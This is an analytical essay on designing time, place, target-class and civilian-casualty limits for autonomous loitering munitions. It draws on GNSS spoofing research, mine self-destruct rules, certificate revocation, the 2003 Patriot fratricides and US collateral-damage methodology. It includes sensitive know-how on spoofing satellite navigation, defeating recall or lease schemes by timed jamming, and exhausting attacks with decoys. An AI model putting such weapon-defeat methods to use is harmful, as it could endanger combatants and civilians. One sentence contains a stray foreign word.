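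In *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replayed signals to a commercial receiver that supports OSNMA, and the signals passed its authentication check. They also got forged messages past the check on a software receiver, in principle for any location they chose. The forgeries worked only because the researchers had also falsified the receiver's clock. A clock that no outside signal can reset would block the forgeries, but not genuine signals that an enemy rebroadcasts immediately.

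Armed forces can also use encrypted satellite signals, in which a secret code shapes the signal itself. An enemy without the key cannot forge these signals but can still record and rebroadcast them. EUSPA plans a further Galileo service to protect the distance measurements. It also argues that OSNMA already makes replay harder because an attacker cannot predict parts of the signal. That unpredictability hinders an attacker who must prepare a signal in advance, but one who relays the satellites' signals as they arrive does not need to predict them.

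A relayed signal always arrives late, so a sufficiently accurate clock could detect the relay, but the munition's clock is not accurate enough. Relaying a signal over 10 km adds about 33 microseconds. Without a trusted signal to correct it, a clock that drifts by one part in a million could be wrong by that much after 33 seconds. After four hours its error could reach 14 milliseconds, in which light travels about 4,300 km. The clock can still enforce a 06:00 deadline, for which an error of milliseconds is negligible.

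Other equipment can make spoofing harder. The European Union's guidelines suggest using several antennas to find the direction of a signal, since a single transmitter on the ground sends all its signals from one direction, unlike satellites spread across the sky. They also suggest comparing the position calculated from satellite signals with an estimate from inertial sensors. At 03:00 the munition could reject any satellite-derived position more than 1.85 km from its inertial estimate, because drift could not explain a larger gap.

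This comparison fails if the software accepts each satellite position as a new starting point, since an enemy could then move the munition a little at a time. It is safer to apply the rule for clocks, so that a doubtful signal may make the munition hold its fire but never extends the area in which it may attack. Under that rule, satellite signals cannot restore any of the area lost to drift, and the munition still has nowhere to attack after 04:10.

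### Recognizing the ground

A camera can correct the drift without using radio. Visual navigation software compares the view below with stored images of the area. When it finds a match, such as a road junction or a bend in a river, it replaces the inertial estimate with a more accurate position. Suppose it finds a match every ten minutes, accurate to 50 m, and the inertial estimate drifts by about 310 m between matches. The total error then stays below 360 m, which is small enough for the munition to confirm that it is inside the box across about 85 per cent of the box's area all night.

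The invented mission takes place mostly in darkness, so visual navigation would need a thermal camera or something similar. Cloud could hide the ground, and snow or shelling could change its appearance. If two villages looked alike, the software could report a precise position in the wrong place. The inertial estimate would expose a large mistake but not a small one. Visual navigation also makes the separate check depend on image recognition. If the targeting AI did the map matching too, a single fault could misplace the munition and misidentify its target.

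A commander without such cameras could launch three munitions at a time, at 02:00, 03:00, 04:00 and 05:00. Each group would start with a reliable position and stop attacking after an hour, though the flight to the box would use up part of that hour. Fewer munitions would be overhead at any moment, so they might miss a radar that switched on only briefly. But if news of the refugees arrived just before the 03:00 launch, the commander could still keep nine of the twelve munitions on the ground.

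## Self-disarming mines, web certificates and the problem of recall

Launching the munitions in groups lets the commander hold back only those still on the ground, because a munition already in the air may never receive a cancellation. The commander can instead give each munition a *lease*, a short authorization that lapses unless a new message renews it. Weapons designers faced a similar problem long before loitering munitions existed, because an ordinary mine cannot receive orders.

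### Mines that stop on their own

In 1907, states meeting at The Hague agreed not to lay unanchored contact mines, which drift and explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them" (State Department, Office of the Historian). The same article requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss their targets (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

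The rule for drifting mines resembles a one-hour lease because the hour starts when control is lost. Under a similar rule, a munition that lost contact for good at 02:30 would have to stop attacking at 03:30, although the invented order lets it continue until 06:00. A US Naval War College article, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that the treaty has never been strictly applicable in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern mines that detect a ship without contact. The article still concludes that the treaty influenced the customary law on sea mines.

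*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), which belongs to the same convention as the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, sets numerical standards for land mines. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand outside marked and guarded areas must meet the same standards. Scattered anti-tank mines need similar mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no figures for them.

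A mine can self-destruct only if its timer and detonator work. As a backup, the mine depends on a part, such as a battery, that runs down permanently, after which the mine no longer works. Fuel limits a loitering munition in a similar way. If technicians load only enough for a flight that ends at 06:15, the munition can't attack at 08:00, even if its clock or software has failed.

### What the Gulf War left behind

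The protocol's percentages are design standards, and mines on a battlefield may do worse. In the 1991 Gulf War, US forces used about 118,000 self-destructing mines, which they could set to destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon puts the failure rate at one in 10,000, which implies about 12 failures. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002) reports that a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of Kuwait found 1,977 failed mines.

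The Department of Defense called the contractor's data questionable. The contractor had listed 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces reported firing only 432. GAO could not establish whether the contractor had misidentified many mines or the military's records were incomplete. But the contractor also found 1,046 duds of the Gator, a mine that aircraft drop in canisters, out of 116,770 that the services reported using. If the contractor identified these correctly, at least 0.9 per cent of Gators failed, about 90 times the claimed rate, even if the other sectors contained none.

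A 1998 Army manual supports a higher rate without relying on the contractor, stating that 2 to 5 per cent of US scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended. But the Pentagon's mine office told GAO that none of the almost 67,000 mines it had tested at a proving ground over 14 years remained live. Both could be true, since field manuals also warn that these mines become less reliable on sand, snow and hillsides. Failed mines are also not always dangerous. In a test of another US system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one of those could still explode.

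Even a 5 per cent failure rate would meet the later treaty standard of 10 per cent. But the evidence undermines the Pentagon's claim of one in 10,000, and a commander who relied on that claim would send troops into the area too early. Military procedures allow more room for error. Mines with a four-hour setting start to self-destruct after 3 hours 12 minutes, so that none should remain at the stated time. Bomb disposal teams wait 22 days, the longest setting plus a 50 per cent margin, before approaching dud Gators. With the same margins, the first munitions in the invented mission would stop at 05:12, and friendly troops would stay out of the box until 08:00.

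A munition that checks a token should fail more safely than a mine, which stays dangerous if its timer fails. The munition can't attack until its check succeeds, so a dead computer should leave it unable to attack. The mine figures are more relevant to munitions that come down without attacking. At least four of the twelve will do so, because the order permits only eight attacks. If engineers built them to self-destruct and 2 to 5 per cent failed to do so, a force that flew this mission every night would leave an unexploded munition on the ground every 5 to 12 nights.

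Friendly units also have to know where and when an authorization applies. The 1996 protocol requires armies to record where and when they scatter mines, along with the self-destruct setting. In the Gulf War, according to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units ended up in minefields they didn't know about. A friendly air-defence crew that drove into the invented mission's box at 05:00 would be in similar danger unless someone had told it about the order.

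On 2 December 2025 the Department of War (2025), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an interim policy that still limits US forces to mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a backup in case that fails. The policy leaves geographic limits to the rules of engagement for each operation. It also lets the services buy systems that a person can activate when a threat appears and deactivate when it subsides. Operators could then revoke a mine's authorization before it expired, if the deactivation signal arrived, but an enemy who learned how to send that signal could walk through the minefield.

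### Certificates that expire in six days

Web engineers have much more practice at cancelling digital permissions. A website's certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to that site, and browsers check it before trusting the connection. If a thief steals the matching private key, the certificate still looks valid. The organization that issued it, called a certificate authority, can add it to a revocation list for browsers to download. It can also run an online service, called OCSP, where browsers can check whether a certificate is still good.

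A browser that gets no answer from the status service must either refuse the connection or carry on without the check. If it refuses, a broken status server can take working websites offline. Helme recalls in *Let's Encrypt to end OCSP support in 2025* that few site owners wanted to depend on a server they did not control. If the browser carries on, an attacker who controls the network can defeat the check by blocking the answer. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that browsers either skipped the check or did it in a way that gave no security benefit. Meanwhile, Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, was answering about 12 billion status requests a day.

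Let's Encrypt switched off its certificate status service, OCSP, on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, because each request showed the certificate authority which site a visitor was opening. Google Trust Services set 1 May 2026 as the date for dropping its own service (*October 2025*, 2025). Revocation lists, which OCSP was supposed to improve on, remain in use. Let's Encrypt originally had no plans to publish such lists but changed its mind in 2022, according to heise online's *Schedule published*.

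Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, compared with about 90 days for its ordinary ones, so revoking them matters much less. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) calls revocation unreliable and presents the short-lived certificates as a way to rely on it less. They do not contain the address of a revocation list, as Let's Encrypt (2025) announced beforehand. They are optional, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default.

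Six days is far too long for a munition flying over refugees, but leases apply the same idea over shorter periods and have some of the same drawbacks. Let's Encrypt notes that short-lived certificates practically require automation, and so would leases that need renewing every few minutes. If a computer at headquarters sends the renewals, a current lease shows only that nobody has stopped the mission, not that anyone has reconsidered it.

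Renewals can also reveal information, as the status requests did. If a munition transmitted a request for each renewal, its signals would help the enemy locate it. Headquarters could instead broadcast renewals that the munitions receive without answering, but then the commander would not know which munitions still had permission.

### What a ten-minute lease costs

Suppose headquarters broadcasts a signed renewal every two minutes, and each munition has a 30 per cent chance of receiving each one, independently of the others. Each renewal a munition receives restarts its ten-minute lease, which cannot run past 06:00. Each renewal includes its expiry time, so an enemy gains nothing by recording it and replaying it after that time.

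The lease lapses if five attempts in a row fail, which has a probability of

0.7⁵ = 0.168

After the first few minutes, a munition therefore has permission to attack 83 per cent of the time. The chance that it keeps permission without a break for all four hours is about 0.01 per cent. On average, it loses permission about six times a night, for just under seven minutes each time. At a typical moment, about ten of the twelve munitions have permission.

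| Length of lease | Share of time with permission | Chance of no lapse in four hours | Longest delay before a recall takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 83% | 0.01% | 10 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 97% | 35% | 20 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 99.5% | 85% | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 60 minutes |

Engineers could instead divide the night into fixed ten-minute slots and let any renewal in one slot authorize the whole of the next. An unbroken night would then require at least one renewal in each of 23 slots, and the chance of this would rise to about 1.5 per cent. But a renewal received at the start of one slot would last until the end of the next, so a recall could take nearly 20 minutes.

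To recall munitions on leases, headquarters only has to stop broadcasting renewals. If it stops at 03:00, when the commander hears about the refugees, every ten-minute lease has lapsed by 03:10. A cancellation message repeated every two minutes would usually reach a given munition sooner, but after five attempts about two of the twelve would still not have received it. Headquarters should therefore stop the renewals and send the cancellation. The enemy should not be able to tell the two kinds of message apart, or it might learn to let renewals through and block the cancellation.

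If the enemy jams every signal from 03:00 onward, munitions on ten-minute leases still stop by 03:10 instead of 06:00. They also stop if there are no refugees and the commander wants the attack to continue. A jammer that could block a recall under revocation can instead disarm the force under leases. The Strategic Air Command accepted the risk of losing an attack this way for bombers that turned back unless they received an order to proceed.

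### When jamming comes in blocks

Real jamming is correlated from one attempt to the next. A jammer running at 03:00 is probably still running at 03:02, and it may affect every munition in the area. Suppose the link works from 02:00 to 03:12 and then fails for the rest of the night. Each munition still receives 30 per cent of the renewals, but ten-minute leases now give it permission for only 82 minutes, or 34 per cent of the night, and all twelve munitions stop together at 03:22. One-hour leases would last until 04:12, covering 55 per cent of the night.

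An enemy who knew that leases lasted ten minutes could disarm the whole force by jamming continuously for that long, and the air-defence crews could then switch on their radars as the aircraft approached. With one-hour leases the enemy would have to jam for an hour, which would give the commander's side more time to find the jammer, but a recall could also take an hour.

For the invented mission, a lease of 20 or 30 minutes seems a reasonable compromise if the commander expects patchy jamming. If the commander expects no renewals to arrive, a lease only makes the order end earlier.

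Permission could also shrink in steps. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, proposes "authority decay" for military sensing systems, such as drones and ground sensors, that lose contact for minutes to weeks. The longer a device goes without contact, the fewer privileges its credentials carry. In the invented mission, after ten minutes of silence a munition might lose permission for any attack that it estimates would kill civilians, and after thirty it might lose permission to attack at all. An enemy would then have to jam communications for thirty minutes to disarm the force, while the refugees would have some protection after ten. The munition would have to detect the refugees, however, or its estimate of civilian deaths could remain at zero. Campbell's paper has not been peer reviewed, and its evaluation consists of calculations and projections, not field tests.

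### How permission returns

A munition also needs a rule for regaining its permission after jamming. In another article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that permission should shrink immediately but recover slowly. He describes a loitering munition that loses its link and satellite positioning while smoke or decoys confuse its sensors. If one clean reading restored full permission, an enemy could influence when the munition may attack by switching a jammer on and off. He adds that intermittent jamming can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming.

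Permission might also switch on and off repeatedly when the evidence is close to a threshold. Engineers prevent this in other equipment by setting separate thresholds for on and off, so a heating system might switch on at 19°C and off at 21°C. Oktenli would require good evidence to persist for some time, confirmation from an independent source, or new input from an operator before restoring permission. He would also tie the restored permission to the evidence that justified it, so that a munition cleared to attack one radar could not use that clearance to attack another. He expects the rule to depend on the weapon, and to differ, for example, between a short-range defensive system under mass attack and a munition near civilians.

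If slow recovery applies to leases, munitions can spend much longer without permission to attack. Suppose a munition whose ten-minute lease has lapsed needs two successful renewals in a row, rather than one, before it may attack again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, the average wait rises from 7 minutes to 29, and the long-run share of time with permission falls from 83 per cent to about 53. Requiring three in a row would raise the average wait to about 1 hour 43 minutes.

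Oktenli's rule would bring little benefit for signed renewal messages, because an enemy without the key can't forge even one. It is more useful for sensors and navigation, because an enemy may be able to fake a target image or a satellite position for a few seconds.

Oktenli anticipates the objection that his approach rewards jamming, because an enemy who knows that interference narrows a weapon's permissions can jam continuously to create a safe area. He replies that the enemy is already attacking communications and navigation, and that keeping full authority on degraded evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have designers decide before the mission what a weapon may still do when its evidence is degraded. It might continue to navigate, track a target, relay data or return to a designated area, and it might still attack some target classes if several independent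 onboard sensors agreed.

Tracking a radar without attacking it does not help a pilot who has to fly past it, so the objection stands whenever the weapon is no longer allowed to attack. The exception for well-confirmed targets is a better answer, because a munition could keep its permission to attack a radar if it detected radar pulses and a thermal camera also identified the antenna. But onboard sensors can't replace a recall message from the commander.

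Oktenli also wants testers to plot a weapon's permissions throughout a simulated electronic attack, to check that they shrink at the right point and do not return too early. He reports that a Pentagon test manual already calls for electronic attacks and degraded conditions but does not require this measurement as standard.

### Who holds the recall key

Under NSPM-11, no company may be able to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, so a manufacturer clearly could not hold the key that cancels a mission. Leases make the rule harder to satisfy, because a manufacturer that ran the renewal server could disarm the munitions by not renewing their leases. A bankruptcy or contract dispute could have the same result. The armed forces would have to run the server themselves and ensure that the munitions did not also need a software licence that could expire.

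The armed forces should使用 a separate key for stopping missions. An enemy who steals a key that can only cancel orders can ruin one night's attack. A stolen renewal key is worse, because the enemy could keep the munitions authorized after headquarters had tried to stop them, but only inside the box and before 06:00. The commander's signing key is the most dangerous to lose, because a thief could use it to issue new orders.

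More people can hold a cancellation key because it can do the least harm to civilians. The deputy commander, higher headquarters and perhaps the lawyer who reviewed the order could each have a separate key and cancel the mission alone, and the signature would show who had done so. But each additional key gives the enemy another chance to steal one, and each holder might cancel by mistake when pilots are relying on the attack.

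It is harder to decide who should control renewals if the commander dies or loses contact with headquarters. A deputy who takes over may know less about the mission, but if nobody is allowed to take over, a strike on the commander's post could disarm the force. If a server renewed leases automatically until 06:00, the mission would continue until then with nobody in charge. The server could instead require a person to confirm the mission every hour. If the commander died just after confirming at 03:00 and nobody replaced them, renewals would stop at 04:00, and munitions on ten-minute leases would lose permission by 04:10.

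## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and limits on target class

A munition with a current lease, an accurate clock and a reliable position can still destroy the wrong object. The invented order permits attacks only on air-defence radars, but the munition relies on its own recognition software to identify them. US Patriot batteries fought in the 2003 Iraq war under a similar limit. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US defense secretary, writes in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) that the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In less than two weeks they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

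### Choosing a mode in advance

Air-defence crews choose before an attack how their system will behave. On US warships with the Aegis combat system, they do this partly by setting doctrine, the rules described earlier. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, describes a function for entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select automated system reactions" to threats and surroundings. A rule might let the ship fire automatically at anything that approaches above a certain speed and does not identify itself as friendly. NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, says operators select the weapon, but Aegis automates critical tasks when speed is essential.

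The Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who worked with air-defence systems for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works in lower and more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step.

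A crew that switches to automatic mode approves a class of future shots, much as the commander in the hypothetical mission does by signing the order. Both approvals depend on how programmers defined that class earlier.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot system misidentified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the Patriot battery. The system sent an identification query and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the interceptor killed both men in the Tornado.

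The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. The inquiry concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

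Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment is meant to catch this kind of error. A ground station sends a coded radio signal, and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. All coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado did not reply. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's IFF equipment before engine start, and the inquiry thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.

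According to the inquiry, an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shot. The system treated the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft was hostile, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either, just like a missile.

The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged a real ballistic missile the day before. That success probably made the next warning more believable.

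US investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules of engagement, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A signed token that allowed self-defence only against anti-radiation missiles would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile.

### The F/A-18

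After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before any shot. Hawley says they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare for a shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley believes its seeker found the aircraft while searching for the reported missile.

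Accounts of the false track differ. Hawley attributes it to electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce a false missile trajectory, or "ghost track". According to US Central Command's summary, in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet for a missile, and the air-defence coordination centre, which provided a second opinion, repeated the error by labelling the jet's path a missile track. These accounts could all be true if the radars created the ghost track while following that jet.

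The standby setting worked as an escalation gate, but the officer who ended standby did not realize, or had forgotten, that this would fire a missile. The duty officer's approval in the invented mission should therefore state plainly that the munition will attack. A general command such as "ready" should never complete an authorization.

The Defense Science Board found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack better than conditions with many friendly aircraft in the air, and recommended more operator control. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the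 war, since ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the loss of trust more catastrophic than the incidents themselves. That loss did no visible military harm in 2003, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that the Patriots needed to stop.

### When the people misread the data

More operator control helps only if operators can understand what the system shows them. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, a warship with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. According to Ding, the official investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would. The crew reported that it was descending toward the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

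The display gave the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to work that out by comparing readings taken at different times. Only about four minutes passed between the aircraft's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, told Ding that he had argued fiercely for an indicator showing the rate of change. His managers objected that the display had limited space and that operators might get too much information.

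Another possible cause is that Aegis gave the airliner a new identification number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have been misled by accurate information about the wrong aircraft.

The Patriot crew accepted a wrong label, while the *Vincennes* crew drew a wrong conclusion from largely correct data. A person can correct a machine's label only with other evidence and enough time to consider it. An officer in the invented mission who receives one blurred image captioned "air-defence radar" has little basis for disagreeing with the label, even without automation bias.

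### The label and the object

The commander wants the munitions to attack only radars, but the token can only restrict them to objects *labelled* as radars. The munitions assign those labels themselves, so the machine that the order is supposed to restrict also determines when the restriction applies.

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) discusses a test of knowledge from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Under this test, a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. The Patriot failed this test with the Tornado, because its screen showed an anti-radiation missile when none was there. A munition that correctly labels a radar might also fail, if it would have given the same label to a water tanker parked in the same place.

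A wrong label can also make the civilian estimate wrong. Suppose the software mislabels a bus as a radar truck and assumes that only soldiers are nearby. It could forecast zero civilian deaths for an attack that would kill 20 passengers. That single mistake would make the attack appear to satisfy both the limit on target class and the limit of two civilian deaths.

### Why most flagged objects can be wrong

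Recognition software can have a low error rate and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose the box contains 1,000 objects that might resemble a radar, but only 10 are air-defence radars. The software detects 95 per cent of the radars and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everything else:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 radars flagged

990 × 0.02 = 19.8 other objects flagged

On average, 19.8 of the 29.3 flagged objects are not radars. About two in three flags are wrong because other objects outnumber radars by 99 to 1. If the munitions used their eight attacks on flagged objects at random, they would hit two or three radars and five or six other objects, and the token would register all eight attacks as permitted.

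The imbalance between friendly flights and enemy missiles was much greater in Iraq. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile. The batteries fired on two of those flights, which is only about one in 20,000, but those were two of the Patriot's 11 engagements. A test report that gave only the error rate per flight would have made the system look very safe.

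The 95 and 2 per cent in the example are invented, and there appear to be no comparable public figures for real weapons. Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can guide themselves to a target, but no test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to show how much camouflage, decoys or unfamiliar terrain reduces their accuracy. Videos of successful strikes are a poor substitute, because armies have little reason to publish their failures. Many of these drones only have to follow a vehicle an operator has already chosen, which is easier than finding an air-defence radar among 1,000 objects.

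ARI argues that brittleness, the tendency to fail in unusual situations, is a design problem that operators cannot correct once a weapon is in service. It wants weapons certified before the government awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is most likely to fail. For the invented mission, a useful certificate would give the detection and false-alarm rates in each kind of terrain, with and without decoys. The commander could then estimate how many of the eight attacks would hit a radar.

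### Defining the class by a signal

An air-defence radar sends out pulses when it operates, unlike a water tanker or a bus. If the order permitted attacks only on objects whose pulses a separate receiver had detected, it would exclude most of the 990 other objects.

But a signal does not always reveal who sent it. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it, but nobody was hurt. Russia and Ukraine both operate Soviet-designed air-defence systems, so in their war, even identifying the exact model may not distinguish friend from enemy.

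The British inquiry criticised the Patriot's criteria as too broad. The order could be improved further by listing the pulse patterns of the few enemy models known to be in the area, instead of "air-defence radars". This would exclude weather radars and most friendly systems. However, the munitions would not attack a new or modified enemy radar, which might put pilots in danger.

The enemy can also switch off its radars. This protects the radars from the munitions but stops them from guiding missiles at aircraft, so the commander may still achieve much of the mission's purpose. Decoy transmitters are a bigger problem, because eight convincing ones could use up all eight attacks.

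### A second classifier and the choice to refuse

Engineers could require two classifiers to agree before an attack, but the benefit depends on whether the classifiers make the same mistakes. In the following figures, which continue the example of 1,000 objects, each classifier detects 95 per cent of radars and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects.

| Rule | Radars flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
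|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| Two must agree, with independent errors | 9.0 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Two must agree, but half the first one's false alarms also fool the second | 9.0 | 9.9 | 52% |
| Two of three must agree, with independent errors | 9.9 | 1.2 | 11% |
| One stricter classifier that detects 70% and wrongly flags 0.2% | 7.0 | 2.0 | 22% |

Two programs trained on similar images and using the same camera will probably make many of the same mistakes. A camera and a radar-pulse receiver should share fewer, but the extra sensor adds cost and weight to a single-use munition.

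At least one existing weapon, the SMArt 155 artillery shell, uses the two-of-three rule. It searches for targets within about 150 m using infrared and radar sensors, and attacks without human confirmation if an object meets two of three criteria for shape, material and temperature (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024, *A next-generation protective emblem*). These tests would probably reject a plywood decoy, but not an armoured ambulance built on the same chassis as a troop carrier. The ambulance meets all three criteria and differs from the carrier only in its use and its painted red cross.

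A munition could also be programmed not to attack when its classifier's confidence is low. In the table, the stricter classifier removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but misses three of the ten radars. A commander may accept that, since another mission can look for the remaining three. But the confidence score comes from the same software as the label, so an unfamiliar object can receive both a wrong label and a high score. A confidence threshold would not have helped the Tornado, which had met all the Patriot's criteria.

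Devitt considers a drone that normally relies on its own image recognition, a human operator and outside intelligence. If communications fail, leaving only image recognition, the evidence may no longer justify an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. A rule based on which sources are available is harder to fool than one based on a confidence score. But it would end the invented mission whenever jamming cut the link, unless the order included Oktenli's exception for targets that several onboard sensors confirm.

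### Emblems that machines can read

The red cross marks a building or vehicle as protected, but a weapon's sensors may not recognize it. A painted cross is visible only in ordinary light, so a thermal camera may not show it at night. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that weapons could detect by several means, including infrared markings, radio tags and coded radar signals. The existing law of war already allows protected units to identify themselves with light, radio and radar beacons.

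Such an emblem could improve the gate in the invented mission. The munitions carry a list of protected sites that technicians loaded before 02:00. A field hospital that medics set up at 02:30 would not be on the list, but a beacon could still make a munition stop and refer the decision to a human. Under jamming, this would work only if the beacon's signal got through. Active radio tags have a range of a few metres to several kilometres, but walls and other transmissions reduce it.

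The enemy might put a stolen beacon on an air-defence radar, so Hinck and colleagues consider encryption and authentication that would let a weapon check whether a beacon is genuine. Opposing armies would have to accept beacons from the same issuer and agree on how to cancel a stolen one. Announcing a hospital's position also exposes it to an enemy who ignores the law. Hinck and colleagues note that attackers have struck medical facilities even after the facilities shared their coordinates.

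The Tornado's transponder failed, and a beacon that transmits an emblem can also lose power. Most civilians will never have a beacon at all. A weapon should therefore stop an attack when it detects an authenticated emblem, but it should never treat a missing emblem as evidence that a target is legitimate.

### Tying the order to tested software

A commander who relies on a classifier's test results needs to know that the munitions carry the version that was tested. The order could include a digest, a short string calculated from the tested software. Before each attack, the checking computer would calculate the digest of the installed software and compare the two. An untested update would make the order unusable until someone signed a new one.

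Testing each update before use delays it. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reports that a user test of one Patriot software build began in May 2012 and ended, after repeat testing, in January 2013. An enemy could change its decoys many times in those eight months. The commander would then have to choose between tested software that the new decoys fool and an update that may handle them but has unknown faults. Testing only the changed parts would shorten the delay, but it could miss problems elsewhere, because a change meant to improve recognition of one radar can make the software worse at recognizing another.

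A digest also does not show how good the test was. Directive 3000.09 calls for "rigorous" verification of software and "realistic" testing (quoted with comments in Scharre 2023). Ding describes Aegis trials in which crews could work out the general direction, timing and type of the coming threats. Operational tests of the Patriot had shown that it might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army did not fix the problem before 2003 or include it in operator training. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script.

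The order could state the test conditions along with the digest. If testers had tried the classifier only in open country, the commander could exclude the villages from the box and leave any radars in them to a mission with a person on the link.

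## Civilian casualty thresholds in US and Israeli targeting

A munition that correctly identifies a radar may still kill people who live nearby. To limit such deaths, the hypothetical order forbids any attack with an estimated civilian toll above two. US and Israeli forces have used similar limits, but officers, rather than computers on the weapons, applied them.

### How US analysts estimate civilian harm

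The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) lists five questions that someone must answer before an attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon, or another way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
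5. Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

According to a footnote to the first question, most collateral damage incidents result from mistaken identification, in which case the answers to the other four questions are about the wrong target.

To answer the second question, an analyst draws a circle around the target, large enough to cover the effects of almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory. If the circle contains no civilian building or other protected object, the analyst records a "low" estimate and stops. Otherwise, the analyst repeats the test with smaller circles for particular weapons and fuzes. Even with a "low" estimate, in the first three of the method's five levels, a person standing unprotected at the edge of the circle may have almost a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. A computer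 that stored "low" as zero would lose the record of this risk.

To reduce the harm, a delayed fuze can keep the warhead from exploding until it is underground, so that the ground absorbs the fragments. Most fragments fly forward, so a weapon can also approach from a direction that sends them away from houses, and a loitering munition could adjust its dive to do this. But each restriction can make the attack less likely to succeed and increase the risk to friendly forces.

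If buildings still lie inside the smallest circle, the analyst estimates the casualties in each one and adds them up:

casualties = floor area × share of the building affected × people per unit of floor area × casualty factor

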